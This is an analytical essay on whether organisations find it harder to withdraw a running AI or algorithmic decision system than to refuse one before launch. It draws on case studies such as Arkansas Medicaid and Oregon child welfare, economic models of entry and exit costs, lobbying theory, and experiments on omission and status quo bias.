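# Why withdrawing a deployed AI system is politically harder than never deploying it

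## What the claim says and how it could be tested

In 2018 Denmark decided not to go ahead with the Gladsaxe model, a proposed algorithm for child-welfare work (Redden, Brand and colleagues, *Automating Public Services*, 2022). Arkansas, by contrast, launched an algorithm that cut home-care hours for many people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. One of those affected wrote to ask the state to turn it off, and it took three years and a court ruling before the state gave it up (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, *The Fall of an Algorithm*, 2024).

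Governments and companies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, where the police patrol and which job applicants get interviews. When a system proves harmful, those in charge can try to fix it or stop using it. Many people suspect that stopping is politically harder than never starting, meaning that an organisation will keep using a system despite evidence that would have stopped it from launching the same system. "Politically" here covers everyone whose agreement, money or silence the decision needs, from a minister to a software vendor, but not the technical job of switching the software off. The Danish and American systems did different work under different laws, so the contrast between them illustrates the claim but does little to support it.

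### Launching, mending and stopping

The term "AI system" needs a broad reading, because many of the best-documented cases involve simple scoring rules. Johnson and colleagues count hand-coded rules along with machine-learning models. The definition in Article 3 of the EU AI Act is narrower and covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce their outputs.

Deployment is the start of a system's use for its real purpose. The nearest term in the Act is "putting into service", the supply of a system for first use. Temporary testing in real-world conditions does not count as putting into service if the tester meets certain requirements. Non-deployment is a decision not to launch a proposed system, including one that has only been piloted. Long pilots are harder to classify. Oregon's human services department spent four years piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment before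 halting it. Four years is long enough for people to form habits around a tool and start defending it, even if it is still called a pilot. Any count of withdrawals will depend on whether it includes such cases.

Those in charge of a running system have several choices short of withdrawing it. A pause stops its use temporarily and leaves the final decision open. A repair changes the system, or the rules for using it, and keeps it running. A replacement moves the same work to a different system, so nobody has to do without one. Some cases fall between repair and replacement. After outside investigators found flaws in a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, its maker Epic released a second version with completely different inputs and a different target. Johnson and colleagues class this as repair, though little of the first model seems to remain.

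Withdrawal here means a decision by those in charge of a running system to stop using or offering it. The EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" only for keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It uses "recall" for getting a system back from the organisations that use it, or disabling it in their hands, so most of what people ordinarily call withdrawal is a recall under the Act.

Researchers often use one word for both withdrawing a system and never starting one. Johnson and colleagues use "abandonment" for decisions not to build a system as well as decisions to stop using one. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) call the refusal to build "non-development", but their "abandonment" still includes projects dropped partway through development. Redden and colleagues count paused and cancelled systems together. Cases therefore need to be sorted by the stage each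 system had reached before a count of abandoned systems can be used to measure withdrawals.

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that withdrawing a system seldom restores an organisation to its earlier state, because staff have lost skills and changed their routines, and the system's scores remain in the files. He infers much of this from mechanisms, and concedes that no verified account shows that Amazon's discontinued hiring tool, one of his two main cases, had any lasting effect on how the company hires. The argument still matters for the comparison, because a body that withdraws a system is left in a different position from one that declines to launch it.

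### The same reluctance, opposite results

Launching or not launching, and then keeping or withdrawing, give four combinations.

| | System in use afterwards | No system in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Launch it (an act) | Do not launch it (an omission) |
| After launch | Keep it (an omission) | Withdraw it (an act) |

Launching an AI system changes the default from having no system to keeping the one in place. An official who dislikes making changes and has no opinion about AI will not launch a proposed system, but she will leave it running if a predecessor has already launched it. The same reluctance that protects the public from an untested tool before launch exposes the public to a faulty one afterwards.

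Whether withdrawing a system is harder than never deploying it depends on which choice is the default, and the default does not always change at launch. Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems and collected five cases in which, in the respondent's view, the organisation should have dropped a system before or during development but continued. Once a project has a team and a deadline, cancelling it takes a decision and continuing does not, even though nobody outside has used the product. By contrast, when a permit lapses on a fixed date, someone must decide to keep the system running.

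### Two thresholds

If the claim meant only that not acting is easier than acting, it would be true but trivial. Any action takes meetings, money and signatures that inaction does not, so launching a system is also harder than not launching it. Finding that Arkansas had more trouble removing an algorithm than Denmark had leaving one unused does no more, by itself, than compare an act with an omission.

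The version of the claim worth testing compares two thresholds for the same body, judging the same system on the same evidence. The refusing threshold is how bad the evidence must be for the body to decline to launch the system, and the stopping threshold is how bad it must be for the body to withdraw the system once it is running. The claim is that the stopping threshold is higher. Suppose a benefits office would refuse a tool expected to reject 5 in every 100 valid claims, but would withdraw a running tool only when it wrongly rejected 12. At any error rate between 5 and 12, the office would keep a tool that it would not have launched. The claim would be false if the two thresholds were equal or if the stopping threshold were lower. Economists' models of firms allow for a gap in either direction. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, derived a gap in the direction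 claimed here, while Weeds (1999) showed that a firm may drop a research project while it still promises a profit.

The closest older statement of the two thresholds concerns physical hazards. In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, Huber (1983) observed that US law screened new risks but only set standards for old ones. A company with a new food additive had to prove it safe, and the Food and Drug Administration could refuse it because the agency did not know whether it was. The workplace safety agency, which dealt with chemicals already in use, had to prove a significant risk itself and could require only what industry could afford. The Supreme Court accepted its limit on cotton dust although, by the agency's own estimate, 15 per cent of textile workers would still get the lung disease byssinosis. Huber describes a "wide gap" between the standard for admitting a new risk, which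 must be "acceptably safe", and the standard for excluding an old one, which must be "unacceptably hazardous".

Huber's evidence falls short of the claim about AI in two ways. He compared old products with new ones, but testing the claim requires comparing the same system before and after its launch. He also wrote about regulators judging other people's products, whereas a department with an algorithm is usually judging its own. His conclusion is also a reason for caution, because he thought that the gatekeepers were too strict and that the gap kept safer technology out. The gap alone does not show which threshold is in the wrong place. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that every step creates some risk, "including inaction", and this applies to refusing a useful system as much as to keeping a harmful one.

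"The same evidence" is the hardest part of the test to satisfy, because organisations have only forecasts before launch, while a deployed system has a record that usually includes benefits nobody could show earlier. Deployed systems have also passed any pre-launch checks, so as a group they may be better than the systems that organisations refused. An organisation that demands more evidence to withdraw a system than to refuse one may therefore do so because it knows more about the deployed system.

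### What would show a gap

The most direct sign would be that organisations withdraw a smaller share of deployed systems than the share of proposed systems they refuse, when the evidence against both is equally bad. Nobody can yet calculate both shares. Chappidi and Singh point out that projects that end early leave thin records, and that public databases of AI incidents mostly describe systems already in use.

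Delay is easier to measure, but the result depends on when the count starts. Oregon halted its pilot two weeks after an Associated Press story about it and four years after the pilot began. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public heard of it, so a count from the first day would mix secrecy with reluctance to withdraw. The relevant delay starts when the people in charge have the evidence. Johnson and colleagues found that some owners gave up a system within hours of the discovery of harm, but such a case counts against the claim only if the evidence was no worse than what would have blocked a launch.

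The claim would also gain support if more people had to agree to stop a system than to launch it. A department head might start a trial alone but need the finance office, the vendor and the legislature to end it. Launches can also need approval from budget and procurement offices, so a test would have to count the people required for each decision. If the owner won't stop a system, its critics need a court or a regulator, which was by far the slowest route in the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied. Lawyers for Medicaid beneficiaries in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, and over $40,000 on experts, to reach a settlement.

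Another sign is a heavier burden of proof for stopping, which courts can impose. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), a road-safety agency had revoked a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, and the US Supreme Court held that an agency must explain rescinding a rule more fully than never making one. The Court added that removing a rule may be easier to justify where doing so saves money. Pierce (2026) reports that federal courts still require agencies to explain a change of direction. The judgment in *State Farm* concerns federal rules, so it applies to AI only where such a rule requires the system's use. Outsiders can face a different burden. An advocate for disabled people in Missouri told the public radio station KBIA (2024) that a class action against the state's new home-care algorithm would have to wait until enough people had lost services and been harmed.

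Finally, withdrawn systems might come back, though this supports the claim only if they return more often than refused systems do. Malta stopped a programme of video surveillance and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction product PredPol, its maker changed the company's name and kept selling to other cities, but that is evidence about vendors more than about the police department that withdrew the product. Refused systems also return. Johnson and colleagues cite Missouri's algorithm as one that officials dropped before it could do harm, but Missouri had only postponed it. The Missouri Code of State Regulations now contains the algorithm, and by October 2024 advocates were telling KBIA about clients who would no longer qualify for care.

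### Three explanations of a gap

If the gap is real, there could be a good reason for it, because removing a system may take more work than refusing one. When courts struck down algorithms that set care benefits, officials scrambled to build another process and train human assessors. Johnson and colleagues call this a "domino effect" and found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to give up.

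Costs alone can make a system harder to withdraw than to refuse, even if nobody makes a mistake or gives in to a lobby. Let *b* be the benefit of running the system, *h* the harm that the evidence points to, *K* the cost of launching it and *X* the cost of removing it, all in the same units. A body that weighs these correctly launches only if *b* − *h* is greater than *K*, so it refuses once *h* passes *b* − *K*. It withdraws only if the harm exceeds the benefit by more than the cost of removal, so *h* must pass *b* + *X*. The threshold for withdrawing is therefore higher by *K* + *X*. With a benefit of 10, a launch cost of 2 and a removal cost of 3, the body refuses at a harm above 8 and withdraws at a harm above 13. If costs fully explain the gap, it should shrink when the organisation keeps staff and money ready to do the work without the system. It should grow with money that cannot be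 recovered, as *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* predicts for firms in a market. An organisation can also create a real removal cost itself, by dismissing the people who used to do the work.

People may also misjudge because of two biases that psychologists describe. Omission bias is judging harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting, and status quo bias is preferring the present arrangement because it is the present one. Either would push the gap above *K* + *X*, so a gap should appear even in an experiment where removal costs nothing and nobody lobbies. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a check for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test*. As the EA Forum describes it, a person who thinks a change would be bad should consider the same change in the opposite direction. If that also looks bad, they should explain why the present arrangement happens to be right. For example, an office that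 resists scoring fewer claims by algorithm could ask whether it would like to score more. Bostrom and Ord grant that there is often a good explanation, and the cost of switching is an obvious candidate.

The remaining explanation is that organised interests prevail. Huber wrote that old risks have "identifiable and self-aware constituencies", while consumers who lose when a new product is refused never find out. It therefore matters who feels an effect and whether they know it. An effect is concentrated when a few identifiable people each feel it strongly, as the Arkansas patients felt the loss of their care hours. It is diffuse when it is spread thinly, or when its victims cannot tell that they are affected, like residents of Pittsburgh who did not know that an algorithm was helping to direct the police. A launch can bring concentrated benefits to a vendor with a contract or a unit with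 a new tool, which gives them a reason to defend the system. In the arithmetic, their share of *b* then weighs more than other people's share of *h*. If this is right, the gap should vary with who gains and who is hurt even where removal costs the same, and it should close or reverse when the victims are the organised side.

The explanations often predict the same outcome, so easy cases are poor evidence for choosing between them. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments use on people who may not know of them. Chatbots cost little to remove because few other systems depend on them, and their users see the harm and can complain in public. Their quick removal therefore fits the cost explanation and the interests explanation equally well. Cases where the two explanations predict different outcomes are more useful, such as a system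 deep in an agency's daily work whose victims are organised, or a cheap stand-alone tool whose victims don't know it exists.

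## Theory: who defends a system once it is running

If organised interests explain why withdrawing a system is harder than never deploying it, the system must have stronger defenders once it is running than it had as a proposal. Political economists have given several reasons why a launch might produce such defenders, but they disagree about who the defenders are. In some of their models, a launch instead creates the opponents who later get rid of the system.

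One example illustrates most of the arguments. Suppose a city is considering an AI tool that sorts building applications. Over its life, the tool would save 400 builders $5,000 each, or $2 million in total. Its fees and errors would cost each of the city's 500,000 residents $6, or $3 million in total, so the tool would leave the city $1 million worse off. Lobbying the council costs a person $600 in time and expenses.

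### Few gainers, many payers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest does not by itself make people act together. In a large group, each member benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they contributed, and one contribution barely affects the outcome. Small groups with a lot at stake therefore organise more readily than large groups with little at stake. No resident in the example will spend $600 to save $6, even if sure of winning. A builder has $5,000 at stake, so it is worth lobbying without the others if that raises the chance of success by more than 12 percentage points. Each builder would still prefer to leave the work to the others, but if all 400 take part, they spend $240,000 to protect $2.0 million.

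In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or are spread across many. The building tool belongs to what he called client politics, where a few people gain and the many who bear the costs seldom notice. Withdrawing it would reverse the pattern, since each resident would gain a little and the builders would lose a lot. Wilson thought such measures pass only when someone takes up the unorganised majority's cause and makes it a public issue.

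Governments can build a coalition against a programme themselves. Ontario's government under Doug Ford ended the province's cap-and-trade programme, which put a price on carbon emissions. According to *How do populist discourses influence policy termination?* (2025), from Policy & Politics, the government built a wide coalition against the programme by calling it a "slush fund" and tying it to unrelated complaints about energy prices. The programme ended quickly despite lawsuits and protests from environmental groups. The same government relied on a vocal minority when it tried to repeal a sex-education curriculum, and that repeal was far less durable.

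Concentrated interests alone, however, cannot explain why withdrawal is harder than refusal. Coate and Morris (1995) pointed out in *Policy Persistence* that farmers who can lobby to keep a subsidy could also have lobbied to get it. By the same reasoning, the 400 builders who would defend the tool should have campaigned for its launch. A council that gave in to them both times would be as willing to launch the tool on bad evidence as to keep it, so withdrawal would be no harder than refusal. Withdrawal can be harder only if the launch itself changes something.

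### Gainers who do not yet know who they are

Launching a system can show people how much they stand to gain or lose from it. Suppose the city has 4,000 builders and nobody can tell beforehand which 400 the tool will favour. Each has a 10 per cent chance of gaining $5,000, an expected gain of $500, which is less than the $600 cost of lobbying, so none of them lobbies. Once the tool is running, 400 builders know that they have $5,000 to lose, so each has reason to spend $600 defending it. The tool does the same good and harm in both situations, but the council hears from these 400 builders only after launch.

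Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that this kind of uncertainty can matter even without lobbying, among voters who are rational and do not mind risk. In their example, 40 per cent of people work in a sector that a trade reform would favour, and 60 per cent work elsewhere. Everyone in the favoured sector and a third of the other workers would be better off by 0.2, while the remaining 40 per cent of the population would be worse off by 0.2. None of the workers outside the favoured sector knows whether they will gain, so each expects to lose 0.067 on average, and they vote the reform down. If a government imposed it anyway, the 60 per cent of voters who gained would want to keep it.

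Fernandez and Rodrik saw this pattern in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened the economy to trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the reform's firmest defender. These cases fit the model, but Fernandez and Rodrik used them to motivate it and did not test it against reforms that failed.

Their paper also gives a reason to expect the opposite of the claim about AI. In another of its examples, 10 per cent of people work in the favoured sector, and the reform would give 30 per cent of the population a gain of 0.3 and the other 70 per cent a loss of 0.067. Before the vote, each person in the larger sector expects a small gain of 0.015, so everyone votes yes. Afterwards the 70 per cent discover that they have lost, and they can repeal the reform at the next vote. If voters instead reject a reform, they never learn who would have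 gained from it, so they have no reason to change their minds. Fernandez and Rodrik concluded that the bias protects the arrangement in place before the reform, which in the case of AI is having no system.

The building tool behaves in the same way if its harm is more concentrated. Suppose the $3.0 million loss falls on 600 applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects, at $5,000 each. These applicants have as much reason to organise as the builders, outnumber them, and have $3.0 million at stake against the builders' $2.0 million, so withdrawal becomes easy. They may not have opposed the launch, though. If 12,000 applicants each faced a 5 per cent risk of wrongful rejection, the expected loss was only $250 a person, too little to pay for lobbying. Here the launch creates opponents as well as defenders, so the gap in difficulty between withdrawing the tool and never deploying it can close or reverse.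 This happens only if the 600 know that the tool was responsible, which they may not learn from a rejection letter.

A vendor changes the example in a different way. It knows before launch that it would gain, because it would hold the contract. It can therefore lobby for the launch as hard as it would later lobby against withdrawal. Its influence weakens the asymmetry by lowering the council's standards for launch, which does not help the residents.

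### People who arrange their affairs around a system

The comment *Resistance to Reform* (2004) uses Fernandez and Rodrik's own trade model to answer their second illustration. A reform encourages people to move into the activities it rewards, and those who have moved will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known in advance who would gain and who would lose. The longer people have to respond, the fewer of them would benefit from reversing the reform.

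In a 1999 *American Economic Review* paper, Coate and Morris based a theory of lobbying on this kind of response. Their model has one firm that chooses between two sectors, a policy that favours one of them, and a politician who will accept some loss to the public in return for a payment. Moving between sectors costs *s*. A firm outside the favoured sector must pay *s* to benefit from the policy, while a firm inside would have to pay *s* to leave if the policy ended. The policy is therefore worth 2*s* more to a firm inside the sector than to one outside.

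Suppose the firm earns 10 in the ordinary sector and 13 in the favoured one while the policy is in force, and moving costs 2. The policy is worth 13 − 2 − 10, or 1, to a firm outside the favoured sector. A firm already inside would have only 8 left after moving out, so it would pay up to 5 to keep the policy. If the policy costs the public 8, introducing it for the outsider lowers total wealth by 7. Keeping it for the insider lowers total wealth by only 3, because ending it would also waste the cost of a move. A politician who asks for one unit of payment per unit of lost wealth will refuse the outsider, who offers 1 against a loss of 7, but accept the insider, who offers 5 against a loss of 3. With no moving cost, past policy would make no difference. Coate and Morris therefore expect policies to persist more where people have sunk more money into them.

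Builders can adapt too. Once the tool is reliable enough, they might dismiss the staff who prepared applications by hand and buy software that fits the new process. Suppose removal would now cost each of the 400 builders $8,000 instead of $5,000. Withdrawing the tool would then cost them $3.2 million and save residents $3.0 million. The council should now keep a tool it should have refused, even though the evidence of harm has not changed.

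That conclusion depends on how long the harm would last. If the original gains and costs recur every year but the extra $3,000 for readjusting is paid only once, withdrawal loses $3.2 million and saves $3.0 million in the first year. After two years, it has lost $5.2 million and saved $6.0 million. Adaptation then justifies keeping the tool only if the tool would not run much longer anyway. Builders also have a reason to exaggerate what they have spent, so the council would need to check the $3,000 figure.

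Coate and Morris's result depends on an assumption they call critical, that only the firm can lobby. If citizens were organised, they would outbid the firm whenever a policy destroyed more wealth than it created. Several firms might also fail to defend a policy because each waited for the others to pay. Voters might replace the politician with one less willing to trade public wealth for payments, which the model rules out.

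In Coate and Morris's model, politicians also sometimes refuse a policy that would benefit everyone for a while, because they foresee that nobody will be able to end it. An official might block a useful trial of an AI system for the same reason, unless she trusted an expiry date to end it. Coate and Morris also show that a lender who pays a government to suspend a policy can end it for good, since the firm moves out during the suspension and no longer finds the policy worth lobbying for. By analogy, pausing an AI system long enough for users to make other arrangements may weaken its defence more than an argument about its accuracy would.

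Some people defend a programme they no longer gain from. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, explained that the people in an industry when a programme begins receive a gain, which then becomes part of the price of entering the industry. Those who enter later earn only the regular competitive rate of return (Carden and Moore 2025, *The transitional gains trap*), but they would lose a great deal if the programme ended. In the example, a favoured builder could sell the business for $5,000 more because of the tool and retire with the money. The buyer makes no special profit from the tool but loses $5,000 if the council withdraws it. Anyone looking for the people who profit from the tool today would therefore overlook the buyer, who has the strongest reason to defend it.

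People also have a smaller stake in keeping a system if they always expected it to be temporary. The article *Transitional gains transfers* argues that people thinking of moving to Alaska would allow for the risk that its cash payments to residents might stop. Similarly, a buyer who thought the tool had an even chance of lasting would pay about $2,500 extra for the business instead of $5,000, and would lose only that $2,500 if the tool were withdrawn.

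### Officials and blame

The defenders may also be inside the government. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), the political scientist Paul Pierson developed the idea of policy feedback, in which a policy gives groups resources and reasons to organise, and shapes how officials and the public understand the problem it addresses. His *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) compared welfare cuts under Margaret Thatcher in Britain and Ronald Reagan in the US. Thatcher's government found it easier to cut a state earnings-related pension less than ten years old than Reagan's did to cut Social Security, which had been paying pensioners for decades. If AI systems follow the same pattern, their defence should grow stronger as they age and acquire their own units, budget lines and trained staff.

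Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians mainly want to escape blame for unpopular actions, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. They therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to others or join the winning side once it is clear. A minister who withdraws the building tool will hear from 400 angry builders, but few of the residents who lose $6 will complain if it stays. The minister may do best to wait for a court to order the withdrawal. If a newspaper exposes the harm, keeping the tool becomes the riskier choice, and someone who has defended it for years may drop it within days. Oregon's decision to halt its child-welfare tool two weeks after a news story fits this account, though that tool was still a pilot.

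Voters may not punish withdrawal the way politicians fear. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, reported then-recent findings that voters do not systematically punish governments that cut welfare. This weakens the view that cuts are dangerous, but officials may still act on a mistaken fear. Governments may also have escaped punishment because they cut only where they expected to get away with it.

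Political scientists who study how public programmes end started from the impression that they hardly ever do. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, called termination emotionally unpalatable and politically difficult. Birchall's *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs* recounts Bardach's (1976) view that governments rarely try to end a policy and rarely succeed. When a policy does end, it is usually with a "bang", a single decision after a long struggle and a change of administration, and less often with a "whimper" as the money runs out. DeLeon's list of obstacles includes officials' reluctance to admit a mistake and a programme's ability to take on a new purpose. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to other diseases once there was a vaccine.

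A change of leadership removes one of these obstacles, because newcomers can call the programme their predecessors' mistake. The National-led government that took office in New Zealand in November 2008 ended two programmes for cutting public-sector carbon emissions. Birchall interviewed the programmes' managers and designers and concluded that political ideology was the main reason, though money and inefficiency may have contributed. Evidence can matter much less. Japan went on isolating leprosy patients long after scientists knew that most did not need it, and the policy ended when a skilful leader got the key people to agree.

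Scholars dispute how rare such endings are. Kaufman's influential 1976 study suggested that public organisations are practically immortal. Peters and Hogwood objected that his sample favoured durable organisations, and that he missed any founded and closed between the two dates he compared. A long struggle to close something also does not show that the same government would have refused to open it. The US government needed nearly 50 years to close a leprosy hospital against resistance from patients, staff and the surrounding community, but that resistance could not have arisen before the hospital existed.

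Adam and colleagues (2007), whom Birchall also discusses, expect reform or restructuring instead of closure when politicians badly want to end an organisation and its members can resist. If the same holds for AI systems, those with strong defenders would be repaired rather than withdrawn, and a count of withdrawals would miss the pressure that led to the repairs.

### When costs alone produce a gap

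The earlier comparison of launch and removal costs treated benefit and harm as single sums, but a running system produces both every year. Let *v* be its net yearly value to everyone affected, *r* the yearly discount rate, *K* the cost of starting, as before, and *E* the cost of stopping (the earlier *X*). If *v* never changes, the total value of all future years is *v*/*r* today. Starting is worthwhile when *v*/*r* is at least *K*, or *v* is at least *rK*. Once the system is running, the body has spent *K* and cannot recover it by stopping. It should then stop only if continuing would cost more than stopping, which means that *v*/*r* is below −*E*, or *v* is below −*rE*.

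With a discount rate of 5 per cent, a start-up cost of $10 million and an exit cost of $4 million, the body should start a system if it is worth at least $0.5 million a year and stop it if it loses more than $0.2 million a year. Between those limits, the body should neither start a new system nor stop one that is already running. It should never have launched a system that loses $0.1 million a year, but removing that system would cost more than it would save.

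Uncertainty widens the band. Dixit's model adds changing prices, which give a firm reason to hold out for a better price before it enters and to put up with a worse one before it leaves. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) reaches a related result about building on wild land. If a planner will learn more by waiting, an irreversible step needs a higher expected benefit than a reversible one to be worth taking.

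Suppose a body estimates that its system loses $0.3 million a year, which is past the stopping limit, and that in a year it will learn whether the true value is $0.4 million higher or lower, with equal chances. Stopping now costs $4 million. If the body waits, it first bears an expected loss of $0.3 million. It then either learns that the system is worth $0.1 million a year and keeps it, for a future value of $2 million, or learns that it loses $0.7 million a year and pays the $4 million to stop. Averaged and discounted, waiting costs about $1.2 million, so the body should wait. The stopping limit therefore falls from a loss of $0.2 million a year to a loss of about $0.56 million. If a body that had not launched could learn as much by waiting, perhaps from another city's results, its starting limit would rise from $0.5 million to about $0.86 million. The band between the two limits would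 then double from $0.7 million to $1.4 million.

This is a good reason for keeping a doubtful system, but it is easy to abuse. It holds only if somebody is going to collect the evidence. If no evaluation is planned, the limit goes back to $0.2 million. The exit cost must also not rise much during the wait. With an expected loss of $0.5 million a year, waiting costs about $3.3 million, against $4 million for stopping now. If the body dismisses experienced staff during that year and the exit cost rises to $6 million, waiting costs about $4.3 million, and the body should have stopped at once. When the system's mistakes are irreversible, such as a death after a wrong medical decision, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning can instead support switching it off while the evidence comes in.

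Rare failures make it harder to judge whether to wait. *Political learning from rare events* (2018) models politicians who must learn about rare but costly events before taking a costly, irreversible step, such as closing a government agency. Agencies seldom make the news, so politicians learn slowly. A year without a serious failure is weak evidence that a tool is safe. If a faulty tool causes a serious failure once every two years on average, and failures are independent, it still has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through any given year without one.

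In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can still change a technology early on, when they do not know what harm it will do, but that by the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, if the exit cost starts at zero and rises by $1 million a year, a system is worth stopping after one year if it loses more than $0.05 million a year. After four years, it is worth stopping only if it loses more than $0.2 million a year. A system that loses $0.1 million a year is therefore worth stopping after one year but not after four. Collingridge did not think this inevitable, and advised choosing technologies that would stay cheap to correct.

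### Where the predictions part

The arguments differ in when the gap should be wide and in what would close it.

| Argument | The gap should be widest when | It should close or reverse when |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and Wilson, with Fernandez and Rodrik | Use reveals a few large gainers and the harm stays diffuse | Use reveals organised victims, or the gainers were already lobbying before launch |
| Coate and Morris | Users have spent heavily on adapting | Users can leave cheaply |
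| Tullock | People have paid prices that assume the system will last | Buyers expected it to end |
| Weaver | Withdrawal has visible losers and the harm is out of the news | The harm becomes public, or someone else takes the decision |
| Pierson and Bardach | The system is old and the people who launched it are still in charge | The system is young, or new leaders arrive |
| Start and stop costs | Exit is expensive and useful evidence is on its way | A fallback is ready and waiting would bring no new evidence |

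Timing can help distinguish between some of these explanations. Adaptation and policy feedback should make a system harder to withdraw every year. If the launch matters only because it shows people who gains, the defence should appear as soon as the results are known and then level off. A change of leadership can also help, since an election doesn't change the cost of retraining staff or ending a contract. If a new mayor immediately withdraws a tool that the previous mayor called too expensive to remove, the expense was probably not the main obstacle, unless the new mayor also judges the harm differently.

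Publicity is a sharper test when officials already knew what the newspapers later reported. If they had the evidence for a year without acting, then withdrew the system within a week of the story, neither the exit cost nor the users' investments can have changed much in that week. Fear of blame would then be the more likely explanation, though victims may also have learned from the story that the system had harmed them. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations, because officials who fear blame can act before any victims organise, whereas in Olson's argument the victims must organise first.

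## Experiments and surveys on acting, losing and stopping

Lobbying and removal costs can keep a system running even if everyone judges it correctly. Psychologists have investigated whether people also judge an option more favorably because it is already in place. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) mention a medical parallel to the claim about AI, in which many people will not end life-sustaining treatment that they would not have started for an otherwise identical patient.

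No published experiment appears to have given people the same evidence about an AI system and varied only whether the system was already running. The closest experiments involve vaccines, investments, coffee mugs and football teams. Most of their results suggest that people would need stronger evidence to stop a running system than to refuse to deploy it, but some of the experiments most similar to a real withdrawal suggest the opposite.

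### Harm from acting

The best-known evidence for omission bias comes from Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). Participants imagined that a flu epidemic had a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing their child. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10. Most participants answered well below 9, and their average was about 5. Some would accept no risk. The reluctance fell sharply when participants heard that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway.

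The same attitude would lead a benefits official to tolerate far more errors from a tool already running than from a new one. Suppose clerks working by hand wrongly reject 10 claims in every 1,000, and the official considers a wrong rejection she causes by acting twice as bad as one she allows by not acting. Launching a tool is an act, so she will refuse any tool that wrongly rejects more than 5 in 1,000. Once a tool is running, going back to the clerks is the act, so she will withdraw the tool only if it wrongly rejects more than 20. She would therefore refuse to launch a tool that makes 7 errors, fewer than the clerks make, but keep a running tool that makes 15.

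The factor of two comes from the participants who showed the bias, and not everyone does. In an experiment that Baron and Ritov describe, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill. He either recommends a salad dressing the opponent is allergic to or says nothing when the opponent picks it himself. Ten of 33 people thought the recommendation was worse than the silence, and the other 23 saw no difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated this experiment with a larger sample and again found that people judged the harmful act more harshly.

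Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that the vaccine studies had not convincingly shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, or that omission bias caused the reluctance that did exist. Asch, Baron and colleagues found some evidence in real choices. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, they sent questionnaires to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed the bias in hypothetical questions were more likely to resist the real vaccine. This is only a correlation, and parents who already distrusted the vaccine may have answered the hypothetical questions accordingly.

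Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 results from 21 samples. The overall difference between acts and omissions was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Some of their tests suggested publication bias, in which case the true figure is probably lower. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. The bias against acting may therefore affect how others judge an official who withdraws an AI system more than it affects the official's own choice. She may still keep the system running if she fears their blame.

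### An option that is already in place

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. One question asked students to choose among several ways to invest an inheritance. Some read that they had inherited money, while others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the investments and that the cost of moving it was insignificant. Across the questionnaire, students usually chose an option more often when it was already in place. If half of them would choose an option from a neutral list of two, about 59 per cent would choose it when it was already in place, and about 41 per cent when the other option was.

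Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations imply that an option already in place gets half the votes if about 40 per cent of people would pick it from a neutral list, whereas an option that would replace the present arrangement needs about 60 per cent. If councillors behaved like these students, an AI system would need much more support to be adopted than to be kept. A bias of this size matters mainly in close cases. A system that only 10 per cent would pick from a neutral list would still lose if it were already in place, with about 25 per cent of the votes.

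One of their exercises was closer to a decision about withdrawal. Students ran an airline that leased aircraft for one year and then chose again for the next, with no charge for changing. Among students whose first forecast was bad, 62 per cent leased a large fleet, compared with 79 per cent of those who saw a bad forecast after a good year, although many of that 79 per cent had given up one aircraft. Students choosing for the second year also had more fleet sizes to choose from, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable. In two of the four versions, the effect was not statistically significant, and in one of those two it was reversed.

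In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) put two of the original questions to 311 Americans recruited online. A year later, they put the same two and two more to another 316. Three of the four results replicated. The effect was strongest in the question about a public body, a highway safety commission dividing its budget between safer cars and safer roads. The odds of choosing a given split were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current split as when it was a change. The effect was smaller in the question about investments and weak or absent in the one about the colour of a new car, which the buyer could change by asking the dealer.

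Xiao and colleagues suggest participants may have assumed that switching had downsides that were not in the questions. If so, part of the apparent bias is a reasonable guess about what change involves. A councillor who has seen a computer project overrun might make the same guess about removing an AI system, regardless of the briefing paper.

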